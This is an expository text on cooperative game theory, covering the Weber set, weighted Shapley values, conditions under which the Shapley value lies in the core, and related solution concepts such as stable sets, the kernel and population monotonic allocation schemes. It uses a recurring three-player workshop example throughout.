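The Weber set consists of all weighted averages of the marginal vectors, with one weight for each order of arrival. Peters (2015), in *Core, Shapley Value, and Weber Set*, notes that this set consists of the random order values, which are the players' expected payoffs when a lottery decides the order in which they arrive. The Shapley value is the random order value for a lottery in which every order is equally likely.

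Every game has a nonempty Weber set, even if its core is empty. When three voters divide a dollar by majority rule, the second voter to arrive turns a losing coalition into a winning one and collects the dollar. The marginal vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the Weber set contains every possible division of the dollar, but the core is empty. The three-player glove market has the same marginal vectors and therefore the same Weber set, but its core contains only (1, 0, 0).

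The core lies inside the Weber set in each of these games, and Weber proved that it does in every game. Grabisch (2011), in *Ensuring the boundedness of the core of games with restricted cooperation*, treats the inclusion as a classical result and extends it to games in which only some coalitions can form. The usual proof is by induction on the number of players, but Derks found a shorter one that uses a known fact about convex sets.

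The bound from the greedy algorithm also gives a short proof that every stable split is in the Weber set, the set of averages of marginal vectors. Suppose some stable split x were outside it. Since the Weber set is convex, there would be scores for the players under which x does better than every marginal vector. But no stable split can do better than the marginal vector for the order that runs from the lowest score to the highest, so this is a contradiction.

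Every marginal vector of a convex game is in the core, so all averages of these vectors are too, and the Weber set equals the core. Conversely, if the two sets are equal, every marginal vector is in the core, and by Ichiishi's result the game is convex. Peters concludes that the Shapley value is an attractive way to select one split from the core of a convex game.

### Every stable split is a weighted Shapley value

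How strong is the Shapley value's claim to be the fair point of the core? The Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend, the part of its worth that no smaller coalition accounts for, equally among its members. Shapley had considered unequal shares as early as 1953. In a weighted Shapley value, each player has a weight, and the members of a coalition share its dividend in proportion to their weights:

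φ_i = the sum of d(T) × w_i / w(T) over all coalitions T that contain i,

where w(T) is the total weight of T's members. Some players may also have absolute priority over others, in which case a dividend goes only to those members of the coalition who rank highest.

A weighted Shapley value also comes from a lottery over orders of arrival. The lottery fills the order from last to first, drawing each player from those who remain with probability proportional to weight. A coalition's dividend goes to the member who arrives last, and each member's chance of being that player is proportional to their weight. Weighted Shapley values are therefore in the Weber set, so in a convex game they are in the core. A player in a convex game also can't lose by having a larger weight, because it tends to put them later in the order, when they add at least as much as they would earlier.

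Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that every split in the core of any game is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights and priorities. For example, the glove-market split (1, 0, 0) results from giving the owner of the left glove absolute priority. That player then receives the dividend of 1 from each of the two pairs they belong to and the dividend of −1 from the full group, for a total of 1. In a convex game, the core and the set of weighted Shapley values are the same.

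At t = 61, the dividends in the workshop are 24 for the pair A and C, 31 for the pair B and C, and 6 for all three together. The following weights give some splits that someone might propose.

| Split | A | B | C | Weights of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 14 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Nucleolus | 15 | 18.5 | 27.5 | about 1.16, 1.13, 1 |
| Equal split | 20.33 | 20.33 | 20.33 | about 2.57, 1.49, 1 |
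| Double weight for C | 9.5 | 11.83 | 39.67 | 1, 1, 2 |
| The official's choice | 30 | 31 | 0 | A has priority over B, and B over C |

All five splits are stable, and each comes from the same procedure with different weights. So stability can't be a reason to prefer the Shapley value to the other splits in the core of a convex game. The reason has to be its equal weights, which come from the symmetry axiom. No two players in the workshop are symmetric, so the axiom applies only through the unanimity games that make up the workshop game. There it requires, for example, that A and C split their dividend of 24 equally, because neither can earn any of it without the other.

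C might object that a workshop costs money to build and maintain, while A only has to turn up. Someone who defends equal weights can answer that nothing in the worths distinguishes A's part in earning the 24 from C's, so C has to justify a larger share with facts from outside the game. It is reasonable to ask this of C, but such facts often exist. The worths record only what each coalition can earn, not what its members have invested, how hard they work or how many people they represent.

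The Shapley value can change a lot depending on whether we count a group of people as one player or several. Suppose C is a brother and sister who own the workshop jointly, and nobody can use it unless both agree. If we treat them as two players, the dividends of 24 and 31 are each split among three people, and the dividend of 6 among four. The Shapley value then gives the two owners 16 + 20.67 + 3 = 39.67 together, the same as the weighted value in which C counts double. If we treat them as one player, they get 29.5. Both splits are stable, and each follows from Shapley's axioms once we choose whether to count the owners as one player or two.

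## When the Shapley value is stable without convexity

Convexity is enough to make the Shapley value stable, by Shapley's theorem, but it isn't necessary. The workshop game is convex only from t = 55, though its Shapley value is in the core from t = 37. Ichiishi showed that convexity is necessary if every order of arrival has to give a stable split. The Shapley value averages the splits from all the orders, so orders that give a group more than it needs can make up for one that gives it too little.

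B and C could earn 31 without A. In the three orders where A arrives before C, A receives nothing, so B and C get all of t, which is t − 31 more than 31. In the orders B, C, A and C, B, A, they get exactly 31. They can get less than 31 only in the order C, A, B, where A receives 24 for joining C. B and C then get t − 24, which is short by 55 − t when t is below 55. Averaged over the six orders, B and C get at least 31 when 3(t − 31) is at least 55 − t, that is, when t is at least 37.

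At t = 46, each surplus is 15 and the shortfall is 9, so the Shapley value can be stable even though two of the six marginal vectors are not.

### A formula for each group's surplus

The same bookkeeping works for any coalition T in any game. It gives a formula for T's surplus φ(T) − v(T), which is how much more T receives under the Shapley value than it could earn alone. For a coalition S that contains player i, let

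m_i(S) = v(S) − v(S without i),

which is i's marginal contribution to the rest of S.

As in the proof for convex games, all the players enter a main room in a random order, and the members of T also enter a second room in the same order. When a player i in T arrives and brings the group in the main room to S, the group in the second room becomes S∩T, so i receives m_i(S) in the main room and m_i(S∩T) in the second. Together, the members of T receive φ(T) on average in the main room and always v(T) in the second. Their surplus, φ(T) − v(T), is therefore the average difference between their total payoffs in the two rooms.

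As in the formula for the Shapley value, the probability that i's arrival completes S is

p(S) = (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!,

and so

φ(T) − v(T) = Σ p(S) × Σ [ m_i(S) − m_i(S∩T) ].

The outer sum runs over all coalitions S, and the inner sum over the players i who belong to both S and T. The formula underlies a theorem by Izawa and Takahashi (1998) in *n 人ゲームの Shapley 値について* ("On the Shapley value of n-person games"). They derived it algebraically, using a lemma about binomial coefficients instead of the two rooms.

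If T consists of B and C, any coalition S without A contributes nothing, because S∩T is then S itself. Three coalitions remain.

| Coalition S | p(S) | B's difference | C's difference | Sum of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A and C | 1/6 | – | 24 | 24 |
| A, B and C | 1/3 | (t − 24) − 31 = t − 55 | t − 31 | 2t − 86 |

The surplus of B and C is 24/6 + (2t − 86)/3 = (2t − 74)/3. This is −2 at t = 34, 6 at t = 46 and 16 at t = 61, as before.

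One can ask for different parts of this formula to be non-negative, and each choice gives a different condition for stability:

- Every single difference m_i(S) − m_i(S∩T) is at least zero. The game is then convex, because the inequality says that i adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. No group's surplus can be negative, which is a second proof of Shapley's theorem. In the workshop the strictest case is B's difference, t − 55.
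- Every inner sum is at least zero, although some of its terms may be negative. The game is then average convex. The strictest case is 2t − 86, so t must be at least 43.
- The whole expression is at least zero for every T. This is the exact condition for the Shapley value to be in the core. The strictest case is (2t − 74)/3, so t must be at least 37.

| Total t | Stable splits | Stable orders of arrival | Shapley value | Average convex | Convex |
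|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 31 | none | 0 of 6 | unstable | no | no |
| 31 to 37 | yes | 4 of 6 | unstable | no | no |
| 37 to 43 | yes | 4 of 6 | stable | no | no |
| 43 to 55 | yes | 4 of 6 | stable | yes | no |
| 55 and above | yes | 6 of 6 | stable | yes | yes |

Each range includes its lower end. The number of stable orders stays at four from 31 to 55, so that number alone does not determine whether the average is stable. Stability also depends on how far the other two orders fall short.

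### Average convexity

A game is average convex if the marginal contributions of a coalition's members, summed over those members, never fall as the coalition grows:

Σ m_i(S) ≤ Σ m_i(T) whenever S is inside T,

with both sums over the members of S. One member may add less to the larger coalition if the others add enough extra. At t = 46, B and C each add 31 to the other, for a total of 62. When A is present, B adds only 22, but C adds 46, for a total of 68.

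Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games*, credit the idea to Iñarra and Usategui, who published it in 1993 while looking for a condition weaker than convexity that keeps the Shapley value in the core. Sprumont had independently reached the same result in 1990, calling the condition quasiconvexity.

Skoda and Venel prove it by induction on the number of players, an argument that does not need the surplus formula. In a random order, each player is equally likely to arrive last. A player who arrives last receives their marginal contribution to everyone else, and otherwise they receive whatever the smaller game without the last player gives them. Suppose the Shapley value is stable in all the smaller games, and take a coalition T. If the last player k is an outsider, T's members expect at least v(T). If k belongs to T, the others in T expect at least v(T without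 k), and k receives m_k(N). Adding these up over all n possible last players gives

n φ(T) ≥ (n − |T|) v(T) + Σ v(T without k) + Σ m_k(N),

where both sums run over the members k of T. Average convexity says that the last sum is at least Σ m_k(T), which equals |T| v(T) − Σ v(T without k). The right-hand side is therefore at least n v(T), and T has no reason to leave.

Since the definition compares every pair of coalitions, an average convex game stays average convex when some players drop out, so the Shapley value is also stable in every smaller game. This makes the game superadditive, because a stable split of what two disjoint coalitions earn together gives each at least its own worth.

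The Shapley value can be stable in a game and all its smaller games even if the game is not average convex. The exact condition uses the potential, the number that Hart and Mas-Colell assign to each game so that each player's Shapley payoff equals the drop in potential when that player leaves. Treating each coalition's potential as its worth gives a new game. Slikker (1998), in *Average Convexity in Communication Situations*, reports a result of Marín-Solano and Rafels that the Shapley value is stable in the original game and all its smaller games exactly when this new game is average convex.

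A player's marginal contribution to the potential is their Shapley value. In the game on S, these contributions add up to v(S). In a larger game on T, the contributions of the members of S add up to their total Shapley value in that game. Average convexity of the potential game means that this total is at least v(S). In the workshop, the potential of the full group is (t + 27.5)/3, and the condition for B and C is 31 ≤ 2(t + 27.5)/3 − 12, which gives t ≥ 37 again.

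When a coalition's worth depends only on its size, a game is average convex only if it is convex. All members of a coalition then contribute the same amount, so averaging their contributions changes nothing.

Average convexity can also disappear when communication is limited. Slikker studies players who can cooperate only through a network of links. If the network splits a coalition into separate parts, the coalition earns the sum of what those parts earn. Slikker proves that a connected network keeps every average convex game average convex only if it links every player to every other, or is a star in which one central player links to all the others. A line of four players is neither. In Slikker's example with such a line, the full group earns 19 and the restricted game is no longer average convex, but its Shapley value, (3.25, 5.25, 5.25, 5.25), is still stable.

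### Unequal weights

Skoda and Venel extend the result to weighted Shapley values, in which members share each coalition's dividend in proportion to their weights. They multiply each member's contribution by that member's weight before adding up, and prove that if these sums never fall, the weighted value is in the core.

Suppose C has double weight in the workshop. The condition for B and C becomes (t − 55) + 2(t − 31) ≥ 0, so t = 39 is enough, compared with 43 for equal weights. The weighted value is actually stable from t = 33⅔. The equal-weight value is unstable at low t because A receives too much, and the weighting moves money from A to C.

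This matters when a brother and sister own the workshop jointly. At t = 34, if we count the siblings as one player, the Shapley value gives A 5, which is more than the 3 that A adds to the others. If we count them as two, it gives A 2.75, B 5.08 and the siblings 26.17 together, and nobody has a reason to leave. In a convex game, the split stays in the core however we count the owners, but at t = 34 its stability depends on how we count them.

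### The exact condition

Izawa and Takahashi call a game totally convex if the whole expression for T's surplus is nonnegative for every coalition T. Since the formula gives the surplus exactly, the Shapley value is in the core if and only if the game is totally convex. In their example, three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 5 together, each of the other two pairs earns 7, and all three earn 10. The Shapley value is (3, 3, 4), which is in the core, and players 2 and 3 together get exactly the 7 they could earn as a pair. The game is far from average convex, because players 2 and 3 each add 7 by joining the other, a total of 14, but add only 3 and 5 when player 1 is also present.

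The exact condition doesn't make stability easier to test, since it has one inequality for every coalition and is equivalent to calculating the Shapley value and checking each coalition in turn. It is useful for showing why a coalition's Shapley payoffs total less than its worth. A second version, also by Iñarra and Usategui, shows this more clearly. Abe and Nakada (2021) present the two versions together in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*.

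Iñarra and Usategui's version uses the gains from merging. Each coalition S splits into members of T and outsiders, and its gain is what S earns beyond what the two parts could earn separately. The gain counts in T's favour if members of T make up a larger share of S than of the players outside S, and against T if they make up a smaller share. The gain of the full group always counts in T's favour.

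In the workshop, the surplus of B and C is 2(t − 31)/3 − 4. The first term is two thirds of the t − 31 gained when A joins them, and the 4 is one sixth of the 24 that A and C can earn without B.

Exactness, another property of the core, does not guarantee that the Shapley value is stable. A game is exact if, for every coalition, some stable split gives that coalition exactly its worth. Every convex game is exact, since a coalition whose members arrive first gets exactly its worth. In 1978 William Lucas asked whether the Shapley value is in the core of every exact game. Izawa and Takahashi recount that in 1981 Rabie found an exact game of five players whose Shapley value is unstable.

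### How often the Shapley value is stable with three players

With three players the exact condition shrinks to a single inequality. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, subtract the solo worths and choose units so that the full group earns 1. The three pairs then earn a, b and c, with a ≤ b ≤ c. The Shapley value is stable exactly when

c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4.

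The player outside the best pair adds 1 − c to it, so a stable split can give them at most 1 − c. The Shapley value gives them (a + b)/6 + (1 − c)/3, and requiring this to be at most 1 − c gives the inequality. Dehez and Pacini show that if the best pair has no reason to leave, no other pair does.

In their example, single players earn 25, 15 and 20. Subtracting these amounts gives the workshop game with a total 60 lower than the original, and the Shapley value becomes stable when the original total reaches 97.

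They also state the condition in terms of each player's contributions. A player must add at least as much to the other two together as the average of what the player earns alone and what they add, on average, to one other player. A earns nothing alone and adds 0 to B and 24 to C, or 12 on average, so A must add at least 6 to the two of them. A's contribution can thus drop from 24 to 6 when B is already there without making the Shapley value unstable. Convexity would not allow it to drop at all.

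The inequality implies that the Shapley value is stable if the core is non-empty and no pair can earn more than two thirds of the total, after subtracting solo worths from both.

Dehez and Pacini then ask how common such games are. They treat all values of a, b and c between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and consider the superadditive games that have a non-empty core. The Shapley value is stable in 64% of these games, while 40% are average convex and 30% are convex, so slightly less than half of the stable cases are convex. Fukiharu had earlier used a simulation to estimate the share of stable cases at between 60% and 65%.

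| Property | Condition, with a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ 1 | Workshop | Share of superadditive games with a core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core is non-empty | a + b + c ≤ 2 | t ≥ 31 | 100% |
| Shapley value is stable | a + b + 4c ≤ 4 | t ≥ 37 | 64% |
| Average convex | a + b + 2c ≤ 2 | t ≥ 43 | 40% |
| Convex | b + c ≤ 1 | t ≥ 55 | 30% |

If we also count superadditive games with an empty core, which make up one sixth of the total, the Shapley value is stable in 53% of games and 25% are convex. All these shares assume that every value of a, b and c is equally likely, which makes integration easier, but there is no particular reason to think it describes real partnerships. The shares are also a poor guide to larger groups, where Sonthalia and colleagues showed that convex games become vanishingly rare.

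### Building every game with a stable Shapley value

Abe and Nakada describe how to construct all the games whose Shapley value is stable. Their result has a simple form for three players. At t = 46, the surpluses in the workshop under the Shapley value are as follows.

| Coalition | Receives | Worth | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| C | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| A and B | 21.5 | 0 | 21.5 |
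| A and C | 33.5 | 24 | 9.5 |
| B and C | 37 | 31 | 6 |

The surpluses of the three coalitions that contain A add up to 9 + 21.5 + 9.5 = 40, and the totals for B and C are also 40. The three totals are equal in every three-player game because of how the Shapley value weights contributions. Dividing the surpluses by 40 therefore gives balanced weights, as used in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

At t = 34 the totals also agree, at 20 each, but the surplus of B and C is −2, and a timetable cannot have negative hours. The Shapley value is stable exactly when the surpluses form a timetable, so it is not stable at t = 34.

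Every timetable is a mixture of minimal ones. Three players have five minimal timetables: all three work alone, one player works alone while the other two work together (which can happen in three ways), or each pair works half-time. The surpluses at t = 46 are a mixture of four of them:

- 3 units of all three working alone
- 6 units of A alone, and B and C together
- 9.5 units of B alone, and A and C together
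- 21.5 units of C alone, and A and B together.

This reproduces the table. B and C together, for example, have a surplus of 6, and A alone has 3 + 6 = 9.

To construct any three-player game with a stable Shapley value, start with an additive game in which each player earns the intended payoff. Then choose a nonnegative amount for each of the five minimal balanced collections of smaller coalitions, and lower the worth of every coalition in the collection by that amount. These reductions leave the Shapley value unchanged and lower what the affected coalitions could earn by leaving. Abe and Nakada prove that this method produces exactly the three-player games with a stable Shapley value.

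The method works for any number of players, but with four or more, the size of each reduction also depends on the size of the coalition. The number of minimal timetables grows quickly, from five for three players to 41 for four. Abe and Nakada point out that the method also covers other additive rules, such as weighted Shapley values, whereas the two earlier exact conditions apply only to the Shapley value.

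### Games made of links between pairs

For some games, such as graph games, we know exactly when the Shapley value is in the core. In a graph game, each pair of players has a link with a weight, which may be negative, and a coalition's worth is the total weight of the links between its members. The weight of each link is the dividend of the pair it joins, so the Shapley value gives each player half the total weight of their links.

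A coalition S receives the full weight of the links inside it, because both ends belong to S, and half the weight of the links that S cuts, meaning those that join a member to an outsider:

φ(S) = v(S) + ½ × (weight of the links S cuts).

If no link has a negative weight, the game is convex and the Shapley value is stable. If some links have negative weights, the Shapley value is still stable whenever a stable split exists. A stable split gives any coalition S at least v(S) and the other players at least what they could earn without S, so v(N) is at least the sum of these two worths. The difference is the total weight of the links between S and the other players, which therefore cannot be negative. The Shapley value gives S half of this weight on top of v(S), so S cannot gain by leaving.

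For example, an engineer earns 8 with one designer and 5 with another, but the two designers quarrel, which costs 4 whenever both are present, so all three together earn 9. The Shapley value gives the engineer 6.5, the first designer 2 and the second 0.5. This split is stable, although the game is not convex or average convex. It is not even superadditive, since the designers lose money as a pair. If the quarrel cost 6, the three would earn 7 together, but the engineer and the first designer could earn 8 by themselves, so no split would be stable. The second designer's Shapley value would be −0.5.

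The argument relies on S and the outsiders getting equal shares of whatever they gain by joining forces. This is true when only pairs have nonzero dividends, but it can fail when larger groups have them too. The glove market with one left glove and two right gloves has a dividend of −1 for all three players, and its core is nonempty but does not contain the Shapley value.

In games where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the Shapley value is also stable whenever any split is. A stable split remains stable when the players trade places, and the average of all the resulting splits is stable too. That average is the equal split, which is the Shapley value.

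Bando and colleagues give an example in which single players earn nothing, any pair earns 2 and all three earn 3. Each marginal vector gives the first player to arrive 0, the second 2 and the third 1. The first and third players together get only 1, less than the 2 they could earn as a pair, so all six marginal vectors are unstable. Their average, the Shapley value (1, 1, 1), is nevertheless in the core, and is the only split that is.

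### Weaker kinds of convexity that protect only the core

Many researchers have relaxed convexity to find out when some stable split exists, whether or not it is the Shapley value. One recent version is 3-distant convexity, which Mizutani introduced in combinatorial optimisation in 2024 and Bando and colleagues applied to cooperative games in November 2026. It requires the convexity inequality only for coalitions that differ by at least three players, so the inequality may fail when two coalitions differ by the exchange of one player for another. Equivalently, a player's contribution may fall when one more player joins the coalition, but not when two or more do.

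Such a game can have an empty core, but there is a simple test. The core is non-empty exactly when

v(N) ≥ [ the sum of v(N without i) over all players i ] / (n − 1).

This holds exactly when the players' contributions to the full group add up to at least v(N). It is enough to check the timetable in which every group of n − 1 players works for 1/(n − 1) of the time, whereas the Bondareva–Shapley theorem generally requires checking every minimal timetable.

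The proof starts from a timetable with the highest possible total earnings. Suppose it includes two coalitions that differ by at least three players, and neither contains the other. Moving equal amounts of time from these two coalitions to their union and their common members leaves everyone's hours unchanged, and by 3-distant convexity total earnings do not fall. Repeating this step leaves only coalitions that are nested or differ by fewer than three players. Bando and colleagues show that total earnings can then be matched using only the full group and the groups that lack a single player.

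Leng and colleagues found the same test for games with shrinking contributions, but the proofs differ. In those games, giving each player their contribution to the full group and dividing the remaining difference equally always produces a stable split. In a 3-distant convex game, that split may be unstable, even if the game is convex.

Mergers can produce this kind of game. Bando and colleagues consider firms that sell similar products, set their own prices and have lower production costs after merging. In an example with their demand figures for four firms, any merger cuts the cost per unit from 2 to 1. Under the cautious definition of worth, the first firm in a coalition adds 0.92, the second 4.70, the third 4.39 and the fourth 5.99. The second firm adds more than the third because the whole cost saving comes with the first merger, so the game is not convex, but it is 3-distant convex.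 Since the firms are identical, the Shapley value gives each of them 4, and this allocation is stable.

In general, 3-distant convexity does not determine whether the Shapley value is stable. Every superadditive three-player game is 3-distant convex, including the workshop at t = 34. In that game, the players' contributions to the full group add up to 47, which is more than 34, so the core is non-empty, but the Shapley value is outside it.

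The workshop at t = 34 also shows the limits of two other relaxed versions of convexity, since it satisfies both. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* shows that at least one order of arrival is stable if, among any three coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the convexity inequality. Permutational convexity, which Granot and Huberman proposed in 1982, requires a set of inequalities tied to one particular order, which makes that order's marginal vector stable.

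| Kind of game | Is the core always non-empty? | Is the Shapley value always stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | yes | yes |
| Average convex | yes | yes |
| 2/3-convex | yes | no |
| Permutationally convex | yes | no |
| 3-distant convex | only if it passes the test | no |
| Preconvex | not without a further condition | no |

Preconvex games have diminishing returns while groups are small and increasing returns once groups are large enough. Bahel, Trudeau and Wang (2025; journal version 2026) define them in *Preconvex games* by a critical group size at which contributions stop falling and start to rise.

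Suppose, for example, that the first member of a team adds 4, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 7. The total is 16, and the equal split of 4 each is stable, because no smaller team earns more than 4 per member. If the fourth member added only 5, the total would be 14 and an equal share would be 3.5. Every split would then give someone less than the 4 that anyone can earn alone, so none would be stable.

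Bahel and colleagues prove that the core is non-empty if the contributions at the critical size satisfy a condition they call semicohesiveness. They also propose a new rule for dividing the earnings in preconvex games and give a stronger condition under which its split is in the core.

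## Other kinds of stability in convex games

A finished agreement is in the core if no group would gain by leaving it, but it can fail in other ways. A rival proposal may win over enough players, one player may have a threat that another can't answer, members may refuse a newcomer, or everyone may wait for someone else to join first. Convex games do well on the first three problems but not the last. If players receive their marginal contributions on arrival, someone has a reason to wait in every convex game that isn't additive.

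### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution concerns competing proposals. A proposal here is a split that gives each player at least their solo worth. It dominates another if some coalition prefers it and can afford it. A stable set is a collection of proposals that meets two conditions:

- No split in the set dominates another split in the set.
- For every proposal outside the set, some split in the set dominates it.

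In the glove market with one left glove and two right gloves, the splits (x, 1 − x, 0), for every x from 0 to 1, form a stable set. If a proposal gives player 3 anything, players 1 and 2 can divide that amount between themselves, so some split in the set dominates the proposal. No split in the set dominates another, because only one player would gain from the change, and no player can earn anything alone. The core, which contains only (1, 0, 0), is not a stable set because it does not dominate (0, 1/2, 1/2). Only player 1 would prefer the core split, and player 1 alone earns nothing.

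By symmetry, the splits that exclude player 2 form another stable set. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020) note in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness* that some games have infinitely many stable sets, that William Lucas found a game in 1968 that has none, and that there is no general method for finding stable sets. They see these difficulties as the reason the core became the main solution in cooperative game theory.

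Shapley showed in the 1965 memorandum that the core of a convex game is its only stable set. Part of the proof holds in every game. No split can dominate a core split, because a core split already gives each coalition at least its worth, so a coalition can't give all its members more. Every stable set therefore contains the whole core. If the core is a stable set, it is the only one, because any other would also include splits that core splits dominate.

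It remains to show that, in a convex game, some core split dominates any proposal y outside the core. One can build such a split in three steps:

1. Choose a coalition S that receives less than its worth under y, but contains no smaller coalition that does.
2. Divide the missing amount equally among the members of S, so that S receives exactly v(S). Every smaller coalition inside S now receives more than its worth.
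3. Let the other players join S one at a time, and pay each of them their marginal contribution.

Every member of S gets more than under y, and their total is at most v(S), so the new split dominates y. It is also in the core. Take any coalition T. The members of T who belong to S together receive at least v(S ∩ T). The other members of T receive what they added on joining, which is at least what they would have added if only T's members had joined, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem. Together, T's members receive at least v(T).

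Under the proposal (40, 10, 11) in the workshop at t = 61, B and C together receive 21 but could earn 31 on their own, so each gets 5 more. A then joins them and receives the 30 that this adds. The result, (30, 15, 16), is in the core and dominates the proposal.

The third step turns a stable split of a smaller game into a stable split of the whole game. Games in which this is always possible are called extendable. Shellshear and Sudhölter (2009), in *On core stability, vital coalitions, and extendability*, credit Kikuta and Shapley with showing in 1986 that the core of an extendable game is always a stable set. Shellshear and Sudhölter also show that the core is a stable set in some games that are not extendable, so convexity is far from necessary for core stability.

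In the workshop, however, the core is a stable set only when the game is convex. Gillies showed that if the core is a stable set, each player's lowest payoff in it must be their solo worth. Between t = 31 and t = 55, C's lowest payoff in the core is 55 − t, which is more than the 0 that C earns alone, so the core is not a stable set. At t = 34, for example, no core split dominates (17, 17, 0). C would gain by leaving with either craftsman, but the core gives A at most 3 and B at most 10, so neither would give up 17 to join.

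Finding a test for whether any given game has a stable core took decades. Tatiana Kulakovskaya published a condition in 1971, but Sudhölter later found a counterexample. Working from an extract of her thesis, Grabisch and Sudhölter found a correct condition that can be checked in finitely many steps.

### Objections and counter-objections

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed a test based on arguments between two players. Suppose player k thinks player l gets too much under a split x. An objection by k against l consists of a coalition that contains k but not l, and a division of its worth that gives every member more than x does. Player l can counter with a coalition that contains l but not k, and a division of its worth that gives members who were in k's coalition at least what k offered them and all other members at least what they get under x. The bargaining set consists of the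 splits for which every objection has a counter-objection.

In the game where any two of three players earn 3/4 and all three earn 1, the core is empty, but the equal split is in the bargaining set. Player 1 might object to player 2 by offering player 3 a payoff of 0.40 and keeping 0.35. Player 2 can then match the 0.40 and also keep 0.35, which is more than 1/3. Player 2 can match any such offer because player 1 must keep more than 1/3 when making it, which leaves player 2 the same amount.

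The bargaining set always contains the core, because no player has an objection to a core allocation. In convex games the two are equal, as Maschler, Peleg and Shapley proved in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games* (1967; journal article 1972). Their proof uses each coalition's shortfall, v(S) − x(S), which is negative if the coalition receives more than its worth.

Suppose x is outside the core of a convex game, and let s be the largest shortfall of any coalition. If two coalitions both have shortfall s, convexity implies that their union and the set of their common members do too. The full group and the empty set have shortfall 0, which is less than s. Hence some player k belongs to every coalition with shortfall s, and some player l belongs to none of them.

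Player k objects against l with one of these coalitions, C, which has s to share out. Any coalition that l could use has a shortfall below s, and this shortfall is the most l could offer its members in total above their payoffs under x. If the coalition has no members in common with C, convexity makes its shortfall negative, so l cannot even match x. Otherwise, l has to compete with k's offers to the members they share. Maschler and colleagues show that the amounts k must offer to prevent l from succeeding are the worths of another convex game, whose total is less than s. That game has a non-empty core, so k can pay every group of partners enough and keep something extra.

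With the proposal (40, 10, 11) at t = 61, B can object against A by offering C 16 and keeping 15. A has no counter-objection, because A would need to keep 40 and a partnership with C earns only 24.

### The kernel and the nucleolus

Davis and Maschler introduced the kernel in 1965. It is defined by the threats that two players can make against each other. Player k's threat against l is the largest shortfall of any coalition that contains k but not l. If all these shortfalls are negative, the threat is weak, and its size is the least that such a coalition would lose by leaving. A proposal is in the kernel if, for every two players, either their threats are equal or the player with the weaker threat receives only their solo worth.

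At t = 61, the Shapley value is (14, 17.5, 29.5) and the nucleolus is (15, 18.5, 27.5). For each pair of players, the following table gives the least that a coalition containing one but not the other would lose by leaving.

| Coalition | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| With A, without B | 14 | 15 |
| With B, without A | 16 | 15 |
| With A, without C | 14 | 15 |
| With C, without A | 16 | 15 |
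| With B, without C | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| With C, without B | 19.5 | 18.5 |

Under the Shapley value, A would lose 14 by working alone, while B and C together would lose 16 by leaving A out, so A has the stronger threat and could argue for a little more. The nucleolus balances the threats within all three pairs of players.

The nucleolus is in the kernel of every game, but the kernel may also contain other splits, some of them outside the core. In a convex game the nucleolus is the only split in the kernel, a result that *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* credits to the 1972 article. The same split therefore balances every pair of players and makes the smallest margins as large as possible.

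We can also use players k and l from the previous proof to show that a kernel split of a convex game must be in the core. If the split were outside the core, k would belong to every coalition with the largest shortfall and l to none, so k would have a stronger threat against l. In a kernel split, l would then receive only their solo worth. But adding l to one of these coalitions would raise its total payoff by l's solo worth and its worth by at least as much. The enlarged coalition would therefore also have the largest shortfall, contradicting the choice of l as a player in none of them.

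Maschler and colleagues also prove that the kernel lies in the interior of the core, so every coalition except the full group receives more than its worth. The exception is a game that splits into independent parts, such as two workshops that gain nothing from each other. Each part must then receive exactly what it earns, but the same result holds within each part.

### Admitting new members

When a group grows, its existing members may be able to block a newcomer who would make them worse off. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, considered schemes that specify a payoff for every member of every coalition, with each coalition's payoffs adding up to its worth. Such a scheme is population monotonic if no member's payoff falls when a coalition grows.

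Such a scheme is at least as demanding as the core. The members of any coalition S share v(S) when they are on their own, and none receives less in a larger group, so S never gains by leaving.

Sprumont proved that in a convex game, calculating the Shapley value separately for every coalition gives a population monotonic allocation scheme, meaning that no member's payoff falls when the coalition grows. When a new player joins, the existing members still arrive in a random order relative to each other, but each may now find the newcomer already there. By convexity, this cannot reduce what they add. The workshop's payoffs at t = 61 are as follows.

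| Coalition | A | B | C | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any player alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| A and C | 12 | – | 12 | 24 |
| B and C | – | 15.5 | 15.5 | 31 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 61 |

If A and C are already working together and B joins, A's payoff rises from 12 to 14 and C's from 12 to 29.5. If B and C start together, they also both gain when A joins.

At t = 46, the Shapley value gives A 9 and B 12.5. This split is in the core, but A would receive 12 working with C alone, and B would receive 15.5 working with C alone, so each craftsman would vote against admitting the other. The Shapley value is population monotonic in the workshop only from t = 55, when the game becomes convex. Other schemes are population monotonic at t = 46. For example, C could receive 24 in either partnership, leaving A with 0 and B with 7. When all three work together, they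 can keep these amounts and share another 15.

Some games have no such scheme even though every subgame has a nonempty core. In the market with two left gloves and two right gloves, the owner of the scarce glove in any group of three must receive 1, and each of the four players owns the scarce glove in some group. A scheme would therefore have to give all four at least 1 in the full market, which earns only 2. The same market was used to prove Young's impossibility result, which concerns changes in the worths with the players fixed.

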